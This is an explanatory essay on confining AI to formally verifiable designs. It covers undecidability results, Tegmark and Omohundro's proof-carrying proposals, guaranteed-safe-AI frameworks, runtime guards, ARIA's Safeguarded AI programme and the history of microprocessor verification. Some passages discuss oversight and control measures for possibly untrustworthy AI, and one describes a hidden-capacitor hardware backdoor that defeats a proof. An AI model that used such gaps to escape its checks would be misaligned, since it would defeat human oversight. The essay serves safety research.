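# Can learned AI systems be confined to designs that are verifiable by construction?

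## What does it mean to confine a design to what can be verified?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system meets a written specification for every input the model allows. Engineers use it where failures are expensive or deadly, for instance in microprocessors, operating systems and flight software. Some AI researchers want to extend it to artificial intelligence by restricting developers to designs that come with a proof of safety, instead of letting them build systems freely and test them afterwards. Whether this is feasible depends on what such a restriction can achieve and on what kind of object a learned system is.

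### Specification, model and proof

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. A model is a mathematical description of the system. A proof, usually in a form that a computer can check, shows that every behavior the model allows satisfies the specification. The proof applies to the physical system only as far as the model describes that system correctly.

Suppose a pump fills a 100-litre tank, and a controller reads the water level once a second. If the level is below 90 litres, the controller runs the pump for the next second. Otherwise, it keeps the pump off. The pump delivers at most 5 litres a second. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100 litres.

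An engineer could test this controller from a thousand different starting levels, but only a proof would cover every run. Suppose the level is now at most 100 litres. If it is below 90, the next second adds at most 5 litres and leaves it below 95. If it is 90 or more, the pump is off and the level cannot rise. Either way, the level is still at most 100 a second later, so a tank that starts empty never overflows, however long the controller runs. The condition "the level is at most 100 litres" is an invariant. It holds at the start and every step preserves it, so it always holds.

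The proof assumes that the pump delivers no more than 5 litres a second, the sensor reads correctly, and no rain falls into the tank. Such conditions on inputs or surroundings are called environment assumptions. If the pump delivers 15 litres a second, the level can go from 89 to 104 even though every line of the proof is still valid. The broader term "trusted base" covers everything that must be right for the proof to establish what it is meant to, including the specification, the model of the hardware and the program that checked the proof.

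*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified system can therefore still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong requirement. In the paper's example of a wrong ψ, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can meet the requirement by emptying its dirt container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. No proof can catch this error, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against. The paper also notes that ordinary software runs on a fixed and known machine, while designers of AI systems know the environment only in part. This makes φ harder to get right than ψ for AI systems.

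The tank also shows what it means to confine a design. The proof works for any shut-off level up to 95 litres, not just 90, because 95 plus 5 is 100. An operator could let a learning algorithm pick the level from data on water demand. If the algorithm can only pick values up to 95, the tank will not overflow, whatever the algorithm learns, so the property holds by construction. The controllers with a shut-off level of at most 95 form a verifiable design subspace, a set of designs restricted by rules so that every member has the property or is easy to check for it.

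A program can test whether a controller belongs to the set by comparing just one number with 95. This checker is sound, which means that it never accepts a system that violates the property. A sound checker can still reject safe systems, and even one that rejects everything is sound. For example, this checker would reject a controller that shuts off at 97 but slows the pump to a trickle near the top, even though that controller would be safe.

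### Why no checker works for all programs

Mathematicians have known since the mid-twentieth century that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is safe, so such a checker is not an available alternative to restricting the design.

The basic obstacle is the halting problem: deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops". The answer would be wrong either way, so the algorithm cannot exist.

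No checker can decide for every program whether it ever issues some forbidden command, because such a checker would solve the halting problem. Given any program M, we can write a new program that runs M with the command disabled, then issues the command if M finishes. The new program is unsafe exactly if M halts, so deciding whether it is safe also decides whether M halts. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved the general result, now called Rice's theorem. In its usual modern form, it states that no general method can decide any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. Rice added that special methods will exist for particular functions.

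The theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always answers and is always right. It still allows a checker that rejects some harmless programs, a checker that works only on a restricted class of programs, or a rule that programmers must submit a proof with their code. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that it is impossible to decide whether an arbitrary AI model always satisfies a given standard, but that a developer who starts from parts with a proven property, and combines them only by operations that preserve it, can build infinitely many systems that have it.

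Rice's theorem is about a program's behaviour. Questions about its text, such as whether its description has at most 100 states, remain decidable. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants this but considers it irrelevant to AI because safety concerns what a system does, not its source code. The paper describes the theorem correctly but overlooks the reason for restricting designs, which is to find a rule about the text that implies a fact about behaviour.

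### Programs that always halt

*The complexity of loop programs* (Meyer and Ritchie, 1967) describes the classic example, a language with five kinds of instruction. Three copy a number, add one to it, or set it to zero. The other two, LOOP X and END, enclose a block that the machine repeats X times, using the value X had when the loop began. Changing X inside the block does not change the count, so a program that adds one to X inside a loop of length X doubles X instead of running forever.

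Every such program halts on every input. Syntax alone determines whether a program belongs to the class. Each LOOP must have a matching END. The program's text also determines an upper limit on its running time. For a program of k instructions with loops nested n deep, Meyer and Ritchie prove a bound of fₙ applied k times, where f₁ doubles its input, f₂(x) is 2ˣ, and f₃(x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below.

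The class is large. It includes addition, multiplication, powers, the x-th prime number and, according to Meyer and Ritchie, all the arithmetic one is likely to meet outside computability theory. It does not include the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any function computed with a fixed depth of nested loops. It also leaves out loops that repeat until they succeed, where nobody knows the number of rounds beforehand, and this loss matters more in practice.

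The restriction also guarantees less than it seems to. Halting may come too late to matter. Meyer and Ritchie remark that programs that need the bound f₇ would not finish within the lifetime of the Milky Way for inputs larger than two. Other questions stay as hard as before. For example, a program can take a number n, simulate another program for n steps, and output 7 if that program has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. It always halts, but it outputs 7 on some input if and only if the other program halts, so no algorithm can decide in general whether such a program ever outputs 7. Rice's paper closes by noting that considering only the functions that loop programs compute does not make questions about the whole set of outputs any easier. If 7 stands for a forbidden command, then knowing that every program halts does not give us a general way to verify that a program never issues that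 command. Any further property needs a restriction of its own.

Programmers already work under rules of this kind. Holzmann's *The Power of Ten*, a set of coding rules from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, forbids recursion (functions that call themselves) and requires a fixed upper limit on every loop. A loop breaks the rule if a tool cannot prove its limit, even if the loop would in fact end. Code that goes through a list of unknown length therefore needs an artificial cap. A scheduler is meant to run forever, so a tool must instead be able to prove that it cannot stop. Holzmann calls the rules Draconian but defends them because limiting programmers' freedom allows a more convincing demonstration that critical software works.

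Linux applies a similar filter to small programs that users load into its core, the kernel. According to the kernel's *eBPF verifier* documentation, the filter first rejects any program that contains a loop, then simulates every path through each remaining program. Its developers later relaxed the ban so that privileged users could load programs with bounded loops. According to a correction to the kernel's *bpf* code, the relaxed loop check did not work properly in all situations. The filter is part of the trusted base, so a mistake in it can undo the guarantee for every program it passes.

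### What a learned component is

People wrote the tank controller and the loop program, whereas a learned component gets its behaviour from training on data and is usually a neural network.

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. In symbols, a layer turns a list of numbers x into σ(Wx + b), where W is the table of weights, b the list of constants and σ the fixed function. Training starts from random weights. A program feeds in an example, measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for a very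 large number of examples. Large models have billions of weights. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers design the rules of training "but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

Nobody writes down the behaviour of a trained network. An engineer can point to the line in the tank controller that shuts off the pump, but a network that recognises cats has no line about ears. A programmer normally has in mind a reason why the code should behave correctly, and a proof spells that reason out. Training produces weights that worked on the examples, but it doesn't give the developer a reason why they should produce the right behaviour, even though the developer can read every weight exactly.

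Some guarantees are still easy to prove. A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always halts, whatever its weights. This is true even of a network that mistakes every pedestrian for a shadow. Melo and colleagues stress that halting does not make a system aligned (that is, make it do what its makers intend), but they argue that it makes alignment decidable. This is right for a network whose input has a fixed length of L bits, because a computer could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. It is wrong for programs that accept inputs of any length, as the program that may or may not output 7 shows. Even when the length is fixed, trying every input is infeasible in practice. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which gives about 10²³⁶ possible pictures.

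Even halting is no longer guaranteed once the network runs inside a loop. A language model produces text one fragment at a time until it produces an end marker, and nothing guarantees that it will, so developers set a maximum length. An agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly and acts on its answers, adds an outer loop that needs its own limit.

Gumbau Mezquita, replying to Melo and colleagues, raises a different objection. A certificate for one fixed, finite system may be obtainable, though the computation required is often infeasible. But a truly general AI would rewrite itself, and no algorithm can tell for all such systems whether the next rewrite preserves safety. The argument is valid for unrestricted rewriting. If a system may install a new version only after that version has passed a sound check, safety becomes an invariant, like the water level in the tank. Gumbau Mezquita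 rightly counts any such limit as a sacrifice of generality, but the theorem does not establish how large the sacrifice is. Loop programs lose almost nothing in everyday arithmetic, whereas Holzmann's rules ban constructs that many programmers use daily. For learned systems, the size of the loss can be determined only by building them.

### Four routes to a guarantee

Researchers have tried to get guarantees for learned components in four ways, which differ in where the proof sits.

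One way to confine a design is to choose a class in which every member has the desired property. The tank controllers with a shut-off level of at most 95 are such a class. Melo and colleagues give a small example for networks: if the last operation squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the output can always serve as a probability, whatever the training did. A single proof for the architecture therefore covers any weights that training sets. The output can still be the wrong number, though, and how many of the properties people care about can be guaranteed this way is an open question.

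A class of designs may also be worth having even if some of its members lack the property, provided that each one is easy to check. The Linux filter rules out loops, which makes it practical to follow every path through a program and find out whether it is safe, since a program without loops can still be unsafe. Networks can similarly be trained so that an automatic checker can handle them, but each finished network then needs its own check, and some will fail.

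A design can also leave the network unverified and restrain it with a small verified part, called a runtime guard, that inspects or overrides the network's outputs while the system runs. In the version that Melo and colleagues describe, a "judge" program checks every output and replaces those it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any network that halts, however large or opaque, but it requires extra computation and replaces some useful answers with the default. The difficulty is then in designing the judge, because somebody has to specify in computable form what counts as acceptable.

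The last route leaves the network out of the finished product. Developers train a network, work out what it has learned, rewrite that as ordinary code and prove the code correct. Formal verification was made for readable programs like this. But the finished product lacks anything the network could do that the developers failed to extract.

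## Who proposes to build AI this way, and what exactly do they propose?

Several groups of researchers have proposed building AI with mathematical guarantees, but they mean quite different things by this. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, made the general argument that autonomous systems are prone to harmful actions nobody intended, so designers need methods that give high confidence of safety, and proof is the best one available. A concrete plan must also specify what would be proved and what happens to the neural network.

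### A design flow borrowed from circuits

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) starts from the three inputs needed to verify hardware or software: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. If the property fails, the verifier usually returns a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property.

For AI, all three inputs are hard to supply. Nobody can list in advance everything that matters to a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. Engineers often handle an unknown environment by assuming it can do anything within broad limits, but for such a car this would produce so many reports of impossible accidents that the reports would be useless. The system itself may keep changing as it learns. Nobody knows how to write down what it means to recognise a pedestrian.

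Seshia and colleagues avoid the last problem by giving an exact specification for the whole car rather than for the network. "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to formalise and doesn't mention the component that recognises objects. The proof about the car includes the network only as an abstraction, a simplified model that accounts for the network's uncertainty about its outputs. But the car still has to check the distance with its sensors, so the guarantee can fail if they miss an object.

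Seshia and colleagues explicitly model their design flow on the one used for integrated circuits. Engineers describe a digital circuit at the register-transfer level, as a set of storage cells and the logic that computes their next contents at each clock tick. Software then translates this description into gates and wires in stages, with verification steps between them. An alternative is to change the translation algorithm so that its output always satisfies the specification. Seshia and colleagues call both approaches "correct-by-construction", but only the second fits the strict sense of a property that holds for every design the rules allow, because in the first a check can fail and the designer then has to go back and revise the design.

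For a learned component, such a flow would have to generate a suitable training set, update it as needed, choose the network's structure, and use the specification and the environment model during training. The paper poses this as an open question. It also notes that circuit designers have theories for determining when verified parts make a verified whole, but that such a theory was still missing in 2017 for systems with learned parts.

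A proof made at design time depends on assumptions about the environment, so the authors want the finished system to monitor those assumptions as it runs. In the tank example, a flow meter would raise an alarm if the pump delivered more than 5 litres a second. They had extracted such assumptions automatically, but only in simple cases.

### Proved code in place of networks

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI, and the machines it could misuse, should run only with a proof of safety. The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a computer-checkable proof that it will satisfy a given specification. The recipient checks the proof, so they don't have to trust the supplier.

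Making such code takes four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Neural networks already do the first step better than people for many tasks. People control the specification, with help from AI, and AI writes the code and the proof. The proof is therefore about ordinary software that a learned system was used to make. The deployed programs "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. The authors call this controversial.

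Tegmark and Omohundro argue that replacing a trained network with a verifiable program need not reduce performance. Networks learn well because small changes in the weights change the error smoothly, so the training algorithm can work out which way to adjust them. A search through all possible Python programs has no such guidance. Once training is over, this advantage no longer matters, and any program that computes the same function as efficiently will do. That is true if someone finds the program, but the argument gives no reason to expect that, for everything a network does, there is a program that people or machines can reason about. The only comparison they offer is that networks do worse than older methods at interpolation in a few dimensions, which is very different from translation or conversation.

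They propose that a language model could write the code directly, or that a second AI with full access to a trained network could extract the algorithm from its weights. They concede that converting all of one's own knowledge into code may require human-level general intelligence, and some researchers think it would be too late by then.

The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A checker for the proof language Metamath is about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. People would need to understand only the checker and the specification, so even an untrustworthy AI could supply the code and the proof.

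Hardware would enforce the rule by blocking any program that lacks a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's "provable contracts" extend this to physical actions. Suppose terrorists use AI to design a virus. The design program would not output a molecule without a proof that it is safe for humans, the chips in the data centre would not run an uncertified AI, the DNA synthesiser would not operate, and the drones would not fly. Each of these checks needs a formal definition of "safe", and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with properties that are easier to define, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

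In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes the aim as harm "being impossible according to the laws of physics". A proof achieves this only if its model of the hardware is right. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that hides an extra capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logic would remain valid during the attack because its model leaves out capacitors. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore list a formal theory of hardware, with limits on the modelling error, among the problems still to solve.

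Omohundro answers the objection from the halting problem by arguing that nobody needs to verify general software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. This is a good answer, but it means developers have to throw away safe and useful systems for lack of a proof.

The claim in the paper's subtitle, "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence), needs further support. Tegmark and Omohundro appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from them. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have a violation, which a capable adversary may find. This is correct for one fixed machine, and it doesn't need Gödel's theorem, because an exhaustive check of all the machine's states is a proof. But that check may take longer than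 the age of the universe, so a system can be safe although nobody will ever find a proof, and the lack of a known proof does not show a flaw. The argument supports the weaker conclusion that someone facing an adversary who searches better than any tester needs a proof to be certain the system is safe.

### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts these plans and several others into one framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Seshia, Stuart Russell and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. In this framework, a guaranteed safe system needs three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

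The world model makes it possible to prove claims about outcomes. Without one, an engineer can prove that a robot arm never receives a command above a certain speed, but not that the arm never hits anyone.

The guarantee can be a probability. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved a plan safe for n steps within the model, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, that bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, not from the proof.

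Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | Low | Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, with assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: causal models with probabilities, after a full audit by human experts | 4: models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics |
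| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: the verdict of a pool of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc testing | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

At the top level for world models, no world model is needed, because the proof covers every possible world. A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above, which can report after a finite run how much it has left uncovered. Ordinary testing doesn't reach that level. A car that drives a million miles without a mishap probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions, but that estimate may stop holding if human drivers learn to be more aggressive around such cars.

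The difficulty varies enormously between applications. For translating a program from C into Rust, the specification is that both versions do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain classes of security flaw. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. For a system that diagnoses diseases, the proposal calls for a model of the human body. Its proponents respond to doubts about such models by arguing that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

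Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and making the verifier check all of them. Seshia and colleagues had already warned that this kind of modelling produces too many false alarms when the environment is city traffic, and Dalrymple and colleagues do not explain how to avoid that.

This framework allows learned components almost anywhere. It does not restrict how developers make the AI, and the verifier may check either the whole system or one output at a time, so the network can remain unreadable. Networks may also help build the world model or, at level 4 of the specification scale, represent human concepts inside the specification. They then become part of the trusted base, and any proof about the AI depends on a learned component that nobody has verified.

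### Do safe parts make a safe whole?

Melo and colleagues propose assembling AI from parts with a proven property, and they present their argument as support for Tegmark and Omohundro. The principle is the same as for the invariant in the tank, so the approach works only for properties that survive when parts are combined. They demonstrate that a property survives only in the case of halting.

For alignment, the property is approval by their judge, a function J(i, o) that is true if output o is acceptable for input i. Suppose two models always satisfy the judge, and we feed the first model's output m into the second, which returns o. We then know that J(i, m) and J(m, o) are true, but this does not imply J(i, o), which is what we need. For example, suppose a judge accepts an output if it differs from the input by at most 1. A model that adds 1 always passes, but two of them in a row add 2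 and always fail.

The step therefore isn't valid for judges in general. It works for some properties, such as "the output is no larger than the input", and for any judge that looks only at the final output, because the last model alone then determines the verdict. Even then, each way of combining models needs its own proof, because a property can hold for each output but not for their combination, as when two numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1. The gap matters in practice because an agent could take two actions that are each harmless but do damage together. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a judge of single outputs gives no guarantee for an agent that calls the model in a loop.

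Their filter replaces rejected outputs with a default. This gives a guarantee for single outputs, but it would do so however the parts were assembled. The filter also needs a default that the judge accepts for every input, and for a car on a motorway, neither braking nor carrying on is always acceptable.

To make agents halt, the paper suggests giving them a utility function R(s) − C(t), where R is the reward for reaching state s and C is a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. A system that maximises this function will eventually stop. But the formula alone doesn't guarantee halting, because a trained system may not pursue the function its developers wrote down, which is the problem the paper set out to solve. The paper also proposes a counter that forces the system to stop after a fixed number of steps, which does guarantee halting. The authors describe the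 article as a restatement of known theorems, without experiments, and leave the application to language models for later.

### What became of the largest funded attempt

The largest funded attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Its first director was David Dalrymple, first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. One track would develop a language and platform for models, specifications and proofs. A second would use machine learning to help experts build the models and to train verifiable autonomous systems. A third would apply the results. The machine-learning track was to award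 £18 million to a single non-profit organisation.

ARIA dropped that track in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the track was meant to fund would probably arrive soon anyway. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants. ARIA stopped before a team had tried to build the machine-learning part, so the decision gives little evidence of whether the gatekeeper would have worked.

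Nora Ammann, who took over as director, gives a further reason in the revised thesis of May 2026. The programme had hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should only be deployed behind a gatekeeper. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says international agreement on this in time has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA adds that the original applications relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which it now considers falsified. Open availability is a serious problem for any gatekeeper, because even one with flawless proofs protects people only from the AI systems that pass through it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building the check into all powerful hardware, which would require an even broader agreement.

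The £18 million has gone to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write proofs, and to more ambitious versions of those tools. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on systems in which software controls physical processes and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page lists £20 million for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Other teams will then attack the software. AI writes both the software and the proofs in this work, so the product need not contain a learned component.

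The thesis still includes learned controllers. For a network that controls a power grid, a direct proof of stability may be infeasible, so Ammann proposes that AI search for a certificate of stability. The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, never rises as the system runs. If it starts low it stays low, which keeps the system within a safe region. Such a function is hard to find, but a small trusted program can check it. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

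### Which route does each proposal take?

Of these proposals, only Melo and colleagues' aims for a class of designs that are all safe, and their argument establishes this for halting but not for alignment in general. Their filter is a runtime guard. Seshia and colleagues mainly want learned components that are easy to check, built by alternating between training and verification, and they add monitors for the assumptions. The certificates in ARIA's new thesis belong with these checkable designs, while ARIA's original gatekeeper was closer to a runtime guard.

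Tegmark and Omohundro want to leave the neural network out of the final product, either by translating what the network has learned into code or by having AI write the code from scratch. Their hardware checks are also guards, and would stop even a misbehaving AI if the rules were correct. ARIA's cybersecurity work also produces ordinary code, but doesn't extract it from a trained network. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework is compatible with all four routes because it sets a standard for the guarantee without specifying how developers must meet it.

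## What did microprocessor makers formally verify, and how?

Microprocessors are the best-documented industrial test of formal verification, and the best-known argument for it is a division error in Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993. When a program divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, the chip returned about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382.

### The Pentium division bug

The Pentium's predecessor used a form of long division that produced one binary digit of the quotient per step. The Pentium used a faster method, SRT division, which produced two. At each step, the chip chose a quotient digit from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 by using the first few bits of the divisor and of the current remainder to look it up in a table of 2,048 cells. The digit could be slightly too large, because a negative digit in the next step would correct it. But five cells held 0 when they should have held 2, an error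 that later steps could not correct.

Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, worked out the table's contents by examining the chip's transistors under a microscope. He found that 16 entries were missing, but 11 of them have no effect. Intel blamed a script that left out entries when it loaded the table into the design, but Shirriff argues that the engineers made a mathematical mistake. To save time, the chip keeps the remainder as two numbers not yet added together, and the lookup adds only their leading bits. The result can therefore be up to 1/8 smaller than the true remainder. Some boundaries between the regions of the table have to move down by 1/8 to allow for this, but the top one must stay where it is. The missing entries are consistent with Intel having moved that one too. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had already suspected the same error.

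About one random division in nine billion goes wrong on the flawed Pentium. Intel estimated that a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, estimated once every few days and stopped shipping Pentium computers. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed the errors in 1994 during research on prime numbers, and Shirriff knows of nobody else who noticed them in actual use. Intel's testers had found the bug months earlier and thought it trivial. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace the chip for any owner who asked. Replacements and write-offs cost Intel $475 million, according to its 1994 annual report.

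Pratt points out that testing every reachable part of a chip cannot find this kind of error. If engineers believe that no division reads a certain cell, they will not write a test that reads it. Pratt also considers a hand-checked proof worse than no proof, because engineers who trust it see little need for a machine-checked one. It is unclear whether Intel had such a proof. Robert Colwell, an architect of the later Pentium Pro, has written that it did and that the proof was faulty, but Shirriff finds that account hard to reconcile with the chip's design.

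Intel repaired the table by putting a 2 in every unused cell, rather than filling in only the five entries, so it no longer mattered which unused cells a division could reach. This also made the table's pattern simpler and its circuit about a third smaller.

The Pentium's built-in programs were fixed at manufacture, but the Pentium Pro of 1995 could load small corrections to its own whenever the computer started. Intel had added this feature for debugging but came to value it for repairs after the division bug. From the Pentium Pro on, Intel also proved that its processors' arithmetic on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation, was correct. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) explains that Intel's projects usually limited proof to areas where a missed error would be visible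 and costly enough to justify the extra work.

### AMD's division proof

Intel's competitor AMD was preparing its own Pentium-class chip, the K5. It divides by running microcode, a short program inside the chip that consists of simpler operations such as addition and multiplication. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*, proved the following theorem about it. For any numbers p and d in the chip's format, with d not zero, and any rounding mode,

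divide(p, d, mode) = round(p/d, mode).

On the right, p/d is the exact quotient, so the chip returns the result of dividing with unlimited precision and rounding once at the end.

The program has 32 steps. It first looks up a rough value s for 1/d in a table of 128 entries, then improves it twice by replacing s with s(2 − sd). If s is (1 + e)/d, where e is the relative error, the new value is (1 + e)(1 − e)/d = (1 − e²)/d, so each replacement squares the error. The table's error is below 3/512, so two replacements would reduce it to about one part in 850 million if the arithmetic were exact. The chip rounds intermediate results, and Moore and colleagues prove a bound of 2⁻²⁸, or about one part in 270 million. The program then uses this value to compute the quotient in four pieces and adds them up, smallest first, recording whether it has cut off anything that could affect the final rounding.

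They wrote the proof by hand and then turned it into a series of statements for ACL2, a program that accepts only statements it can derive from axioms and earlier results. This required hundreds of auxiliary lemmas. The lookup table was easy to check because ACL2 could compute the error for each of the 128 entries, which took about a hundredth of a second. A similar check against the correct boundaries would have found the Pentium's missing entries.

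The theorem assumes that the K5's adder, multiplier and rounding circuit work as the model describes. It also leaves out special values such as infinity, which AMD tested exhaustively instead. Russinoff's *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider* describes a proof closer to the hardware, covering a later AMD processor's divider from the algorithm down to the register-transfer level. That divider uses the same method as the Pentium's. Russinoff's *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance* reports that AMD modified the K5's square-root program as a result of the analysis it describes.

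### Running a circuit on formulas

A proof like the K5's needs an expert to guide almost every step. Intel based most of its verification on symbolic simulation, which is more automated.

An ordinary simulator sets each input of a circuit to 0 or 1 and works out every signal, gate by gate. A symbolic simulator does the same with variables, so that each signal carries a formula. Take a circuit that adds two 2-bit numbers, a₁a₀ and b₁b₀. Write ⊕ for "exactly one of the two is 1", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". The simulator starts with the right-hand column, as in addition on paper:

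- lowest digit of the sum: s₀ = a₀ ⊕ b₀
- carry into the next column: k = a₀ ∧ b₀
- next digit: s₁ = a₁ ⊕ b₁ ⊕ k
- carry out: c = (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ (k ∧ (a₁ ⊕ b₁))

The specification is that 4c + 2s₁ + s₀ equals (2a₁ + a₀) + (2b₁ + b₀). The tool works out what each output bit should be as a formula in the same four variables, and compares it with the formula from the circuit. It stores formulas as binary decision diagrams, which test the variables one by one in a fixed order. Two formulas that agree on every input have the same reduced diagram, so they are easy to compare, and a single run covers all 16 input combinations.

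Suppose the designer forgot the carry and built s₁ = a₁ ⊕ b₁. The two formulas for s₁ then differ exactly when a₀ ∧ b₀ is true. The engineer learns that the circuit fails whenever both low bits are 1, which is true of 4 of the 16 input combinations. A test finds the bug only if it uses one of those four.

Diagrams can become too large to store, so Intel's simulator also allows a signal to have the value X, for "unknown". The value of 0 ∧ X is 0 whatever X stands for, but 1 ∧ X is X. To check only the lowest digit of the sum, an engineer can set a₁ and b₁ to X. The outputs s₁ and c then become X, but s₀ is still a₀ ⊕ b₀. This result holds for all values of the upper bits, even though the simulator used no variables for them. The simulator can also automatically replace any formula that exceeds a chosen size with X.

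This loses information. A signal combined with itself by ⊕ is always 0, but the simulator evaluates X ⊕ X as X. The simulator is still sound, like the checker for the tank controller, but it may fail to confirm something true.

An engineer could also test the 2-bit adder by trying all 16 combinations. But some Intel instructions take two 80-bit numbers, which makes 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. If a billion computers each tried a billion combinations a second, they would need more than three trillion times the age of the universe. Testing is also slow before the chip exists, because engineers have to simulate it. Kaivola and colleagues report that a simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at 2 to 3 clock cycles a second, while the real chip ran at 2.66 billion. The Pentium made an error on average once in nine billion divisions, and each division took 34 cycles. At 3 cycles a second,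 one computer would need over 3,000 years to simulate that many divisions.

Symbolic simulation cannot handle multiplication in one piece, so engineers split the work. *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* (Schubert, 2003) describes how Intel did this for the Pentium 4. A multiplier first produces many partial products, like the rows of a long multiplication on paper, and then adds and rounds them. Intel used symbolic simulation to show that the circuit forms each row and combines the rows correctly. It then used a theorem prover to show that these two results about bits imply that the output, read as a number, is the rounded product of the inputs.

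### The Core i7 execution cluster

Intel's first large formal verification effort covered all the floating-point circuits of the Pentium Pro, but it was essentially a one-off research project. Intel made proof part of product development with the Pentium 4. That project produced about 14,000 specifications and, according to Schubert, found 18 critical bugs, including a rounding error in multiplication, before the first chips came back from the factory. Intel used proof in addition to a full programme of testing on all these chips.

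Intel used formal verification as the main method for checking one large part of the Core i7, the execution cluster, which does the processor's calculations. Other parts of the chip break each program instruction into microinstructions, and the execution cluster carries them out. It handles over 2,700 different microinstructions, including those for integer and floating-point arithmetic, memory addresses and jumps.

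Kaivola and colleagues proved a theorem of the same form for each microinstruction op and each port p through which it can enter:

D ∧ Dₑ ∧ Dᵢ ⇒ result(p) = spec(op, inputs(p)).

If the three sets of conditions on the left hold, the circuit's output matches what the specification gives for the same inputs. D contains basic conditions for the operation, Dₑ contains environment assumptions about the rest of the chip, and Dᵢ contains conditions on the cluster's internal state. The formula is an instance of the general pattern from Russell and colleagues, in which assumptions φ imply requirements ψ.

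The team then had to justify the assumptions. For Dᵢ, they looked for an invariant. The tank controller's invariant was a single condition, but the execution cluster's combined about 800. A major reason for the large number is that the chip saves power by switching off the clock signal in idle parts, so the team could not assume that every part updates in every cycle. People had to find these conditions by hand, which Kaivola and colleagues call "something of a black art".

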